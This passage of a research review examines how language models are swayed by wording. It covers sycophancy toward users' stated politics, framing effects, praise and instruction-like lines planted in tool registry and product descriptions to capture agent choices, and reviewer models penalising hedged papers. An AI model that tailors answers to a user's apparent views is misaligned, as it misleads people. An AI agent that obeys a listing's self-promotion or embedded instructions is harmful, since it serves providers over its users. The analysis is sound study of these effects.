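In both formats, every model moved towards the side that the wording signalled, by 0.74 points on average. Averaged over the formats, the reversal rates were 16.9% for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The free-text rate for open-weight models is fairly uncertain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

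The results look more like sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the user seems to think, than a simple preference for positive words. Such a preference would not produce these results, because the version that signals support for sending aid uses "unprovoked invasion", a much uglier phrase than "special military operation".

A more careful version of the positive-word explanation is still possible, in which the model keeps track of what each word describes. A negative word for the invasion makes resisting it look better, and "regime" makes the recipient of the aid look worse, so this version predicts the same shift as sycophancy. The terms also imply claims. "Unprovoked" implies that Ukraine did not provoke the war, and a model that accepts this has an ordinary reason to favour aid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms are not strictly equivalent and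 that their design cannot identify the cause.

Sycophancy is easier to establish when the wording of the question stays fixed. Another part of the same experiment placed a short biography of the user before an ordinary survey question. Calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, also found shifts towards the user's stated ideology.

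Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. When the request began "As a conservative Republican", the range fell to 14–43%, and when it began "As a progressive Democrat", it rose to 85–93%.

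Models favour progressive positions by default, but this may partly reflect a guess about who is asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the person gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence, but the large shifts do not depend on it.

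None of this proves that sycophancy explains the contested terms. To test that, a researcher would have to separate the approving words from the opinion of the person using them. For example, a resident could tell a model, "I oppose the council's plan to close the centre to cars," and in half of the runs add that the council calls it "an innovative partnership for a greener city". A model that only matches opinions should give the same answer in both versions, because the resident's opinion is the same. If support for the plan rises when the council's phrase is present, the phrase itself is having an effect. The researcher would then keep the description plain and change "oppose" to "support". If only positive wording matters, the model's answer should not change.

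Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, have already built much of what a researcher would need to test the effect of approving vocabulary on policy advice. They prepared 450 political scenarios with evidence for both sides, and told the model that wrote them to avoid judgmental words such as "innovative". They then varied the user's stated opinion and political identity independently, and found that a model swayed by one was not necessarily swayed by the other. A researcher could add approving vocabulary as a third factor, but would need to test every combination, because opinion and identity together generally moved answers less than the sum of their separate effects.

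### A vote described in two ways

Models might also favour cooperation because it sounds good. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose A or B in an imaginary vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough other people choose it too. Wang and Zhang described these rules in two ways and ran each description 20 times per model. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first description and 68.8% with the second.

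The first description addresses the reader directly. It states, "If you choose option A, you will survive", and adds that you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. The second leaves out the promise of survival for choosing A. In it, B's supporters die if more than half choose A, but "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive." Wang and Zhang call this the cooperative framing, but its only cooperative language is "everyone will survive". Neither description mentions cooperation, solidarity or the common good.

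The second description changes the content as well as the tone. It only implies that A is safe, and it doesn't mention that everyone survives if everyone chooses A. Wang and Zhang treat the two descriptions as logically equivalent, which is true only if the reader fills in these gaps and ignores an exact tie, which the second description doesn't cover. A model that doesn't infer the missing information will find only one outcome in which nobody dies, and that outcome requires B.

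The runs with visible reasoning fit this account. The share choosing B rose from 5.4% with the first description to 81.1% with the second in runs without visible reasoning, but only from 0.3% to 25.4% in runs with it. Reasoning may have helped some models identify that A carried no risk. This comparison was exploratory, and the models in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The size of the gap also varied by model family. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

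The defence that McKenzie and colleagues offer for people may also apply to the models. Someone who describes B as the way for everyone to survive sounds like someone who recommends B, and a model that picks B for that reason is responding to the speaker's apparent opinion as much as to the words.

The 64-point gap is good evidence that a description can reverse a choice, but it doesn't measure the effect of a word like "cooperative". A researcher could measure that by swapping the label "the cooperative option" between A and B while keeping the rules identical.

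## Praise in product and tool descriptions

Product listings allow a cleaner test than votes or policy questions, because a researcher can add praise to a listing without changing the product. Wang did this with software tools for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling programs such as a weather service or an email sender. Agents often find tools in a registry, a public directory where each provider writes its own tool's description. If praise sways agents, a provider can win business by adding it to the description.

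In each trial the agent received one request and two listings, and had to call exactly one tool. Both listings described the tool's function in the same words. To one of them Wang could add a phrase of praise or a checkable specification, with neutral filler to even out the lengths. The praise came in four kinds:

- superlatives, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool"
- social proof, which appeals to what other people choose, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers"
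- authority, such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects"
- outcome framing, which promises a happy result, such as "Leave your users delighted"

Wang preregistered the main study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The study used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano on 11 kinds of task and GPT-5.4-mini on three of them. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often each model chose a tool.

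| Added to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | +7 | +24 |
| Outcome framing | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds, the praised tool's share rose from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. These are increases of about 3.1 and 2.3 in log-odds, compared with 0.90 in the invented swap experiment.

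A single superlative did about as well as a checkable specification, but the specifications were not always very useful. The weather tool's specification, a 9 km forecast grid updated every six hours, hardly matters to someone asking about tomorrow's weather in Paris. In a separate check, one tool had a capability that the task needed and the other had a worse one. Stating this raised the better tool's share by 43 points for nano and 50 for mini.

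Social proof and authority are also borderline cases of praise, since a reader could ask which architects vouched for the tool. Wang calls the results provisional because two blind raters had not yet judged whether any of the phrases made a verifiable claim. The superlatives are the clearest examples of praise and had the largest effect. But "Leave your users delighted" is just as empty and had very little effect, so a pleasant tone is evidently not enough to produce a large one.

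Wang also set aside three types of task until the analysis was final. On these tasks, all four kinds of praise together still raised the tool's share by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect, but with so few tasks the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points.

An earlier, exploratory study compared sales copy with a neutral description of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales copy in about 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92%, GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, GPT-5.4-nano in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. These figures probably overstate the effect of praise, because the sales copy was longer and included words about capability, such as "fastest", and Wang had picked tasks on which earlier runs showed large effects. The direction of the effect, which was the same in all five models, is better supported than its size.

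Claude was the most resistant, and no single kind of praise moved its choices by more than three points. But it tended to pick whichever tool came second, which pulled its average towards 50%. On the two tasks where it had little preference for either position, it chose the tool with sales copy 89% of the time. When Wang gave one of five tools sales copy, Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. The three other models tested picked it every time.

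### Praise for a tool that cannot do the job

Wang also added praise to the description of the worse tool. In one case, the user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. The praised tool could reach at most three recipients, while the tool described without praise could reach 500.

When the praised tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. When the tool had a numerical limit that was too low, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Wang divided the tasks this way only after seeing the data. These listings also had no filler to equalize their length, so some of the rise could come from the praised listing being longer.

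Error rates varied a great deal by task. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one that allowed 2 GB in half of trials without praise and in 80% with it. Praise mostly worsened an existing problem here, perhaps because nano had to compare megabytes with gigabytes. The web search errors are harder to explain this way. When the user needed 15 results, nano chose a tool that returned five in only 8% of trials without praise but 68% with it. All of mini's errors were on web search. In the newsletter case, praise raised nano's error rate only from 0% to 20%.

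Moving the limit from the prose to a labelled field weakened the effect of praise on nano. With the praise still present, nano chose the capable tool 75% of the time across the tasks with numeric limits, up from 49%.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached marketing and authority claims to slightly worse options in shopping, hiring and paper review. The worse product missed one of the shopper's requirements, and the worse job candidate met two of three criteria. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro often recommended the worse option when it carried these claims. But some of the claims, such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF" or a degree from MIT, would be excellent reasons to choose an option if they were true. A shopper might sensibly accept the wrong brand at a tenth of the price. The newsletter case is better evidence about wording, because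 praise doesn't help a tool reach the other 117 subscribers.

### Claims of being the best

Earlier work on tool descriptions had found even larger effects, partly because the edits added more than praise. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description, and tested each pair in both orders.

Adding the sentence "This is the most effective function for this purpose" to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 use the edited copy 4.4 times as often as the original. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, used it 3.2 times as often. The edited copy got about 82% of the use with GPT-4.1 and 76% with Qwen2.5-7B, close to the shares for superlatives in the later study.

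Faghih and colleagues got the best-known result, a ratio of more than seven to one in both models, with a description that also said the function "should be called whenever possible", which is an instruction rather than praise. This kind of instruction alone gave ratios of 3.0 and 2.0. Their largest ratios, above eleven to one, came from a description that also contained a usage example, user numbers and other additions.

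Claims of popularity had a much smaller effect. "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" gave a ratio of 1.3 with GPT-4.1 and made no difference with Qwen. Rewriting the whole description in a professional or casual tone had almost no effect on either model. An explicit claim to be the best seems to matter far more than an agreeable style.

Adding "This function is maintained" to a tool's description was one of the strongest edits Faghih and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 4.8 times as often as the original, while Qwen's use of it barely changed. "Maintained" hardly sounds like praise in ordinary English, but programmers avoid software that nobody updates, so among them it expresses approval, much as "augmentation" does in management. It also gives useful information about the tool.

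### An unknown brand against a famous one

In these tool experiments, the models started with little preference between the two options. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) studies whether marketing language can overcome an existing preference. Chu and Hou offered three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, presumably because they knew the name from pretraining.

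The preference for famous brands was universal, but it mattered mainly when ratings were equal. In a choice between two products, the invented brand won about 6% of the time with equal ratings and 64% of the time when it was rated 0.1 stars higher.

Chu and Hou then made the products equal again and added marketing language to the invented brand's description. Without that language, the brand was chosen about 4% of the time.

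| Added language | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning of harm without the product | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

The "authority" text here cited a peer-reviewed clinical trial with 120 participants and a statistically significant result, which is quite different from an endorsement by software architects. The social proof text included a claim that 92% of users had reported improvement within four weeks. Chu and Hou invented these claims, but a shopper who believed them would have a good reason to buy the product. If the models made a mistake, it was treating a seller's claims as true, which is different from being swayed by approving words.

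The vaguest authority claim, "Formulated with dermatologist input", won only 12% to 15% of choices with each model. The most aggressive version combined a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate from dermatologists. It won 92.5% of choices with GPT-4o-mini and all of them with Gemini, but Claude's rate fell from 55% to 8.8%. Claude's rate also fell, to 21.2%, when the invented trial appeared together with the social proof. Chu and Hou suggest that Claude treated such descriptions as too good to be true. That is plausible, but the aggressive version changed several claims at once, and any of them could have lowered Claude's rate.

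Even mild marketing language can backfire. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked six models to recommend products from lists of ten, with and without changes to one product's description. When the description included social proof, the models recommended the product more often or ranked it higher. Scarcity and exclusivity generally had the opposite effect, and exclusivity cut recommendations of coffee machines by 24 to 30 points. Although "exclusive" is flattering, a product meant for a select few is an odd suggestion for someone who has only asked for a coffee machine. The reported averages include only products whose change was statistically significant, so they overstate the typical effect. Effects were also weaker on real Amazon listings, which are longer and already full of sales language.

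In this earlier study, authority language raised recommendations in some models and lowered them in others. Chu and Hou cite the study as finding that authority language has the strongest effect, but its results don't show that.

### What a claim is worth

To make the effects easier to interpret, Chu and Hou converted each one into the real improvement that would have won the same share of choices:

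value of claim = f⁻¹(share won with the claim)

Here f gives the share that the invented brand wins at each rating advantage, and f⁻¹ gives the rating advantage that corresponds to a given share. The brand won 64.3% with an advantage of 0.1 stars and 76.7% with 0.2. With the authority claim, it won 73.3%, almost three-quarters of the way between the two, so the claim was worth about 0.17 stars. By the same method, the claim was worth a 15% discount or 1.9 times as many reviews. Social proof was worth 0.08 stars, and the three kinds of sales pressure were worth about 0.01 each.

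The figure of 0.17 is an average over three models and is inaccurate for at least two of them. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time when it had an extra 0.1 stars but only 69% of the time when it had the authority claim, so the claim had less effect on that model than 0.1 stars. Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5% as the rating advantage grew but was 55% with the authority claim, so the invented trial had more effect than any rating advantage in the experiment.

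Filandrianos and colleagues made a similar conversion and found that social proof made up for a rating 0.27 stars lower. They also found that advertising a discount without changing the price raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recommendations of coffee machines by 37 points, while halving the price without announcing it raised them by one point. However, the shopper had not mentioned a budget, so a low price was not obviously an advantage, and a discount may suggest that the product is normally worth more.

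In both conversions the claim and the improvement came from separate trials. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead made them compete directly. They took two matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until a model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point is the value of the sentence. For headphones, GPT-4o gave these values:

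| Added sentence | Premium |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| A claim with no content | 1.1% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with the neutral sentence almost every time, just as it did the best-selling pair. Being chosen consistently at equal prices is therefore weak evidence that a phrase has much influence. By this measure, the least informative praise had no more effect than a sentence of filler.

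The premium also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. If a sentence adds c to a product's appeal and each percentage point added to the price removes s, the two balance at a premium of c/s. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than double the price, mainly because it barely reacted to price. Claude Sonnet usually preferred the expert-recommended headphones when prices were equal, but it reacted strongly to price and would accept a premium of only 1.6% for them.

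Two further results from Buecheler and colleagues help separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. Describing a coffee machine as "recommended by audio experts" raised the price GPT-4o would pay by only 1.9%, while a version with suitable experts raised it by 21.6%. Both claims were equally approving, so GPT-4o was responding to their relevance. But GPT-4o would also pay 22.3% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep than for a pair that one buyer in ten returns. The facts are the same, so this is a framing effect, and it is larger than the effect of most of the sales claims. Llama 3.3 70B showed no such preference.

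### When every rival makes the claim

If one sentence of marketing has this much effect, every seller has a reason to add one. Chu and Hou used the same list of ten products and cited the invented trial in the descriptions of one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands. The famous brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8% when one rival made the claim, but was 55.0% with three, 75.4% with six and 93.8% with all nine.

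A brand won about 80% of recommendations when it was the only one making the claim, but less than 1% when nine brands made it. In 1,414 trials where at least one rival made the claim, the models never recommended an invented brand that didn't. Each brand therefore gains by making the claim whatever the others do, but brands gain almost nothing when they all make it, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

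Wang derives a similar dilemma from a simple model in which each tool has a weight, praise multiplies that weight by κ, and a tool's chance of selection is its share of the total. With N tools, praise is worth buying, even when everyone else has it, if its cost is below this fraction of a provider's equal share of the business:

(κ − 1)(N − 1) / [κ(N − 1) + 1]

For nano, κ was about 23, so with two tools the fraction is 22/24, or about 0.92. A few phrases of praise would therefore be worth up to 92% of a provider's usual business.

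The same rule fails badly on the skincare data. One unknown brand citing a clinical trial beat the famous brand by about four to one. By the rule, nine such brands should have beaten it by 36 to one, leaving it with under 3% of recommendations, but it received 93.8%. The claim evidently worked by making one product stand out, rather than by adding a fixed amount of appeal to each product that carried it. When all nine unknown brands cited a clinical trial, the claim may have looked like boilerplate. An approving word such as "innovative" may likewise lose much of its effect when it describes every option.

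### Empty praise and invented evidence

The results of the two main studies seem to conflict on whether invented evidence works better than empty praise. In an exploratory test, Wang added made-up statistics and endorsements to descriptions that already contained plenty of praise, and the tool's share fell by 2 points. In Chu and Hou's study, a vague claim about dermatologists won about 13% of choices, while an invented trial won 73%.

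Much of the gap comes from the different starting points. The invented skincare brand began at 4%, so a rise to 13.5% is an increase of about 1.3 in log-odds. The same increase from 50% would give 79%, which is roughly the rate for software tools described with a superlative. Vague language may have about the same effect in both studies, but the skincare brand was competing with a famous name. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all three models started at 4% and that the effect in log-odds is the same in both settings.

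The test of made-up statistics also left little room for improvement, because praise alone already won at least 96% of trials with three of its four models. Adding the statistics lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 96% to 84%, which resembles Claude's reaction to the most aggressive skincare claims. Both results show that piling on claims can make a description less effective with some models.

The two studies' results do conflict for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both tested. In the tool study, it chose the praised tool in 41% of trials without the made-up statistics and 47% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the skincare study, replacing a vague claim with an invented clinical trial raised its rate from 14% to 55%. One possible reason is that a clinical trial is the evidence a buyer of skin cream would want, while statistics about a software tool may have little to do with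 the request.

The headphone prices, which can be compared within a single experimental design, support the view that substantial claims are worth more than empty ones. But GPT-4o valued the experts' recommendation above the mention of 10,000 customers, even though the recommendation contained no number, study or name. A claim apparently doesn't need to look like data to work as evidence if it comes from experts.

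## Confident and promotional wording in peer review and grading

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that review papers prefer confident wording, such as "our method improves accuracy", to cautious wording, such as "our method appears to improve accuracy", when the results are the same. The study used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a confident style with fewer hedges and more boosters, and once in a cautious style with more hedges and fewer boosters. Its instructions were to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term. Six other models then reviewed one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. In the table, ties make up the rest of the first two columns,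 and a score above 4.5 counts as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
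| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Every reviewer scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini) to 7.0 times as often (Claude). Gemma and Qwen gave nearly every paper a high score, so the wording could hardly change their decisions.

Some of these changed decisions are noise, and a second pair of rewrites gives a rough estimate of how many. Opus also wrote two versions of each paper, one that sounded more like the work of a native English speaker and one that sounded less like it, without adding grammatical errors. No reviewer had a statistically significant preference for either version. Claude Sonnet accepted only the native-sounding version of 7.5% of papers and only the other version of 8.5%, so about 16% of its decisions changed even though it had no consistent preference. With confident and cautious wording, about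 24% changed, and nearly all of those favoured the confident version.

The reviewers evidently detected the difference in English. Four of the six gave the native-sounding papers slightly better marks for clarity but did not raise the overall score. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it scored the native-sounding version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the other version higher. Confident wording had a broader effect, raising all six reviewers' marks for soundness, significance and evidence.

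### A penalty for doubt

The cautious versions differed from the originals much more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Boosters changed less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the cautious ones. The gap in scores could therefore come mainly from a penalty for hedging.

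All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them, by about a tenth of a point. Claude and Gemini scored the confident versions lower than the originals. Gemini's average fell from 5.29 to 4.74, a drop of 0.55 points, while its averages for the confident and cautious versions differed by only 0.22. Rewriting itself seems to have lowered scores, perhaps because Opus also had to delete every mention of an appendix.

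Macharla Vasu and colleagues then edited hedges and boosters separately and gave the edited versions to three of the reviewers. The percentages are out of the 504 papers.

| Edit | Reviewer | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | GPT-5.5 | 7% | 23% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 39% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26% | 40% |
| Added boosters removed from the confident version | GPT-5.5 | 14% | 15% |
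| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14% | 23% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 31% |
| Boosters added to the cautious version | GPT-5.5 | 7% | 21% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 23% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 37% |

Adding hedges lowered scores with all three models. Removing boosters had a significant effect only with Claude. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores, perhaps because a sentence containing both "may" and "clearly" seems to contradict itself. A program made these edits using word lists and simple rules, so some of the edited sentences were probably clumsy. Clumsiness may explain part of the drop when hedges were added, but it is less likely to explain the main result, because Opus wrote both versions used in that comparison in full.

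The preference for confident papers is therefore at least partly a penalty for expressed doubt, which is different from a preference for positive words. "The method clearly fails", for example, is confident but negative. A model could lower a paper's score for every "may" without raising it for "innovative".

### When caution is accurate

A hedge can be informative, since an author who writes "appears to improve" may know of a weakness in the experiment, which gives a reviewer some reason to trust the result less. The instructions also told reviewers not to give vague sections unwarranted benefit of the doubt, but that is not the main cause of the preference for confident wording. In a test on 126 papers, Claude preferred the confident version by 9.0 to 1 with the full instructions and by 8.8 to 1 without the reviewer's responsibilities and criteria.

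Macharla Vasu and colleagues mainly reply that the rewrites left the content intact. The cautious versions scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on two measures of textual similarity, and 72% of the sentences the researchers matched to the originals were identical. On AlignScore, a program that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious versions 0.895. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing.

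These automated checks are good evidence that Opus did not drop results or invent new ones, but much weaker evidence that it kept the claims as strong as they were. Adding "may" to a sentence barely changes its similarity to the original, but it changes what the author is claiming. The rise in AlignScore could mean that the program is too sensitive to hedges, or that the hedges weakened the claims.

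The researchers' sample rewrites of their own paper changed some of its claims along with its style. The paper describes changing the style of a text "while preserving" its content. The cautious version changed this to "while seeking to preserve", which allows for failure. The confident version of another passage turned a requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content into a statement that it does.

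A careful reviewer could therefore justify some difference in scores, but probably not all of it, since both versions contained the same numbers. Among papers the conference had rejected, Claude scored the confident version higher for 37% and the cautious version higher for 5%. Among accepted papers, the figures were 44% and 6%. If Claude rewarded confidence only where the evidence justified it, its preference should be weaker for rejected papers. The difference is small, though conferences also reject papers for reasons other than weak evidence. A better test would use claims of known strength and check whether Claude gives any credit for a hedge that matches the evidence.

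### Whether human reviewers do better

Claude's scores were closer to human reviewers' scores than the other models' were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the human reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for one human reviewer against the others. Claude also had the strongest relative preference for confident wording, so agreement with people doesn't rule out this bias.

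People may well penalise doubt too. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues) cites studies in which uncertain language reduced readers' trust in scientific messages and their sources. The models may even be fairer than people to English that sounds non-native. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 controlled experiment that found preliminary evidence that human reviewers gave the same content lower ratings when the English seemed non-native.

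Most research on human reviewers counts promotional words rather than hedges. It generally uses a list of 139 words that Millar and colleagues drew from successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two experts classed a word as promotional if they could delete it or replace it with a neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. The list includes positive words such as "groundbreaking" and "unique", but also "dire" and "alarming", which promote a project by making the problem sound urgent. Some entries, such as "reproducible" and "interdisciplinary", are often used to make checkable claims.

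Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, applied the list to 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's record and other factors. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, found similar odds ratios in over 11,000 biomedical applications, 1.47 for the foundation and 1.51 for the NIH. The data came from the same foundation and the same kind of university records, so the second study is not really an independent confirmation of the first.

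Promotional words make up only about 1% of a typical application, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of one percentage point is large. An increase of one standard deviation corresponds to about 17% higher odds of success. The raw percentages were 1.02% for successful applications to the foundation and 0.98% for unsuccessful ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length.

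None of this shows that promotional words caused applications to be funded. Peng and colleagues found that applications with more of these words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways and led to papers in more highly cited journals. The words may have been a fair sign of quality, as McKenzie and colleagues argue for framing in general. Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, but they measured the result with a program that rates how positive a text is and didn't show the altered applications to human reviewers.

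Human reviewers of finished papers seem to respond to promotional language only in some cases. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares the introductions of 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* with the reviewers' published comments. Promotional language went with more favourable comments on novelty only among the most novel third of papers, with novelty measured from their references. For less novel papers, the estimates are close to zero and not significant, so they don't support Yang and Zhang's conclusion that promotion backfires there. The journal had accepted every paper in the sample, so the study can't show whether promotion helps a weak paper get accepted.

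Later readers may respond more to promotional wording. In 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, Stavrova and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two words per abstract, predicted 9–14% more citations a year. This is also a correlation, and important findings may lead to both stronger language and more citations.

These studies make it plausible that confident and promotional wording sways people as well as models, but they can't show which it sways more. Finding out would require giving human reviewers the same pairs of rewritten papers.

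### Long words in research scoring

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, made a more direct comparison for complex vocabulary. Three ChatGPT models scored 99,277 articles submitted to the UK's national assessment of university research, based on each article's title and abstract. Kousha and Thelwall compared the averaged scores with reading difficulty, measured by a standard formula that combines sentence length with syllables per word.

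Abstracts that were harder to read received significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas. They received significantly higher expert scores in only nine, and lower ones in six. The individual expert scores no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average, which makes any link between expert scores and writing harder to detect. They also examined 3,000 health and life science articles with individual scores. In clinical medicine, reading difficulty correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with the individual scores. Those individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates, so they reflect one information scientist's judgment of medical research rather than that of a panel of doctors.

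Long words may also reflect the research itself. An abstract describing a "randomised placebo-controlled" trial is harder to read than one describing a survey, and the trial may deserve the higher score. The study's results suggest that ChatGPT rewards complex language more than experts do, but they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the methods it describes.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, partly avoids this problem by counting long general words separately from technical terms. The study covers 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. Human reviewers scored each year's papers at the time, and in early 2025 one family of language models reviewed papers from all eight years with a single prompt. Because the models and prompt stayed the same, a change in the human response that the models don't share probably reflects a change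 in the reviewers rather than the papers.

The table shows how many standard deviations higher an abstract scored when its use of long general words was at the 90th percentile instead of the median.

| Reviewers | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Language model | 0.109 | 0.094 |

In the early years, people and the model rewarded long words about equally. People then stopped, while the model kept giving later papers about the same small bonus. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, and none produced a comparable decline. One explanation is that long words lost their value as a sign of effort once chatbots could supply them. The model may therefore have been relying on a clue that was reasonable to use but later became unreliable.

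The timing does not clearly fit this explanation, because the human preference had already fallen close to zero in 2020 before partly recovering, and the yearly estimates are noisy. Zheng measured vocabulary only in the abstracts, although the model read whole papers. The comparison also does not show that the human reviewers' later judgements were better.

A model can rate complex language highly even when the language is meaningless. AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, in which OpenAI's models often rated pseudo-literary nonsense as high-quality writing.

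### Tact in workplace emails

A pleasant tone can be part of what a grader is supposed to assess. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), players of a game acted as a human resources officer and wrote emails to resolve five awkward situations. GPT-4o judged whether each email achieved its goal. Human players passed 23.5% of the time, Qwen 3 passed 48% and Kimi K2 passed 54%. Language models generally wrote more formal and empathetic emails than the human players did.

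In one situation, the officer had to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening their enthusiasm. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time when they wrote their own emails, but nearly 100% when they rewrote emails by human players. The human drafts apparently contained something useful that the models' usual tone did not provide by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues then had ten models rank the emails and examined those that two models placed at least 20 ranks apart. In three of the five situations, stronger models tended to rank more tactful emails higher, while weaker models favored blunter ones. For the private office, weaker models favored emails that reminded the employee of the higher salary in the new job. Stronger models ranked these emails lower, and the researchers considered the reminder passive-aggressive.

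Gemini 3 Flash rated tact and was also one of the stronger judges, so the finding is partly circular. Two other advanced models gave similar ratings, but they may share its taste. Tact in this study also meant choosing what to say and leave out, so the stronger models' preference for tact may be sound judgement about content. Politeness, which is closer to pleasant wording, distinguished the weaker judges from the stronger ones less well.

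## The pretraining explanation: word frequency and association

Romasanta and colleagues trace trendslop to the text that models learn from, but that explanation conflates three claims. The frequency claim is that models favour words common in their pretraining text. The association claim is that they favour words that usually appear in approving contexts, whether the words are common or rare. The repetition claim is that models repeat the advice most texts give, and use fashionable words only because that advice contains them.

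An experimenter can separate the claims by changing the wording, the question or the case:

| Change | Frequency | Association | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a common approving word with a rare, equally approving one | Preference weakens | No change | No change |
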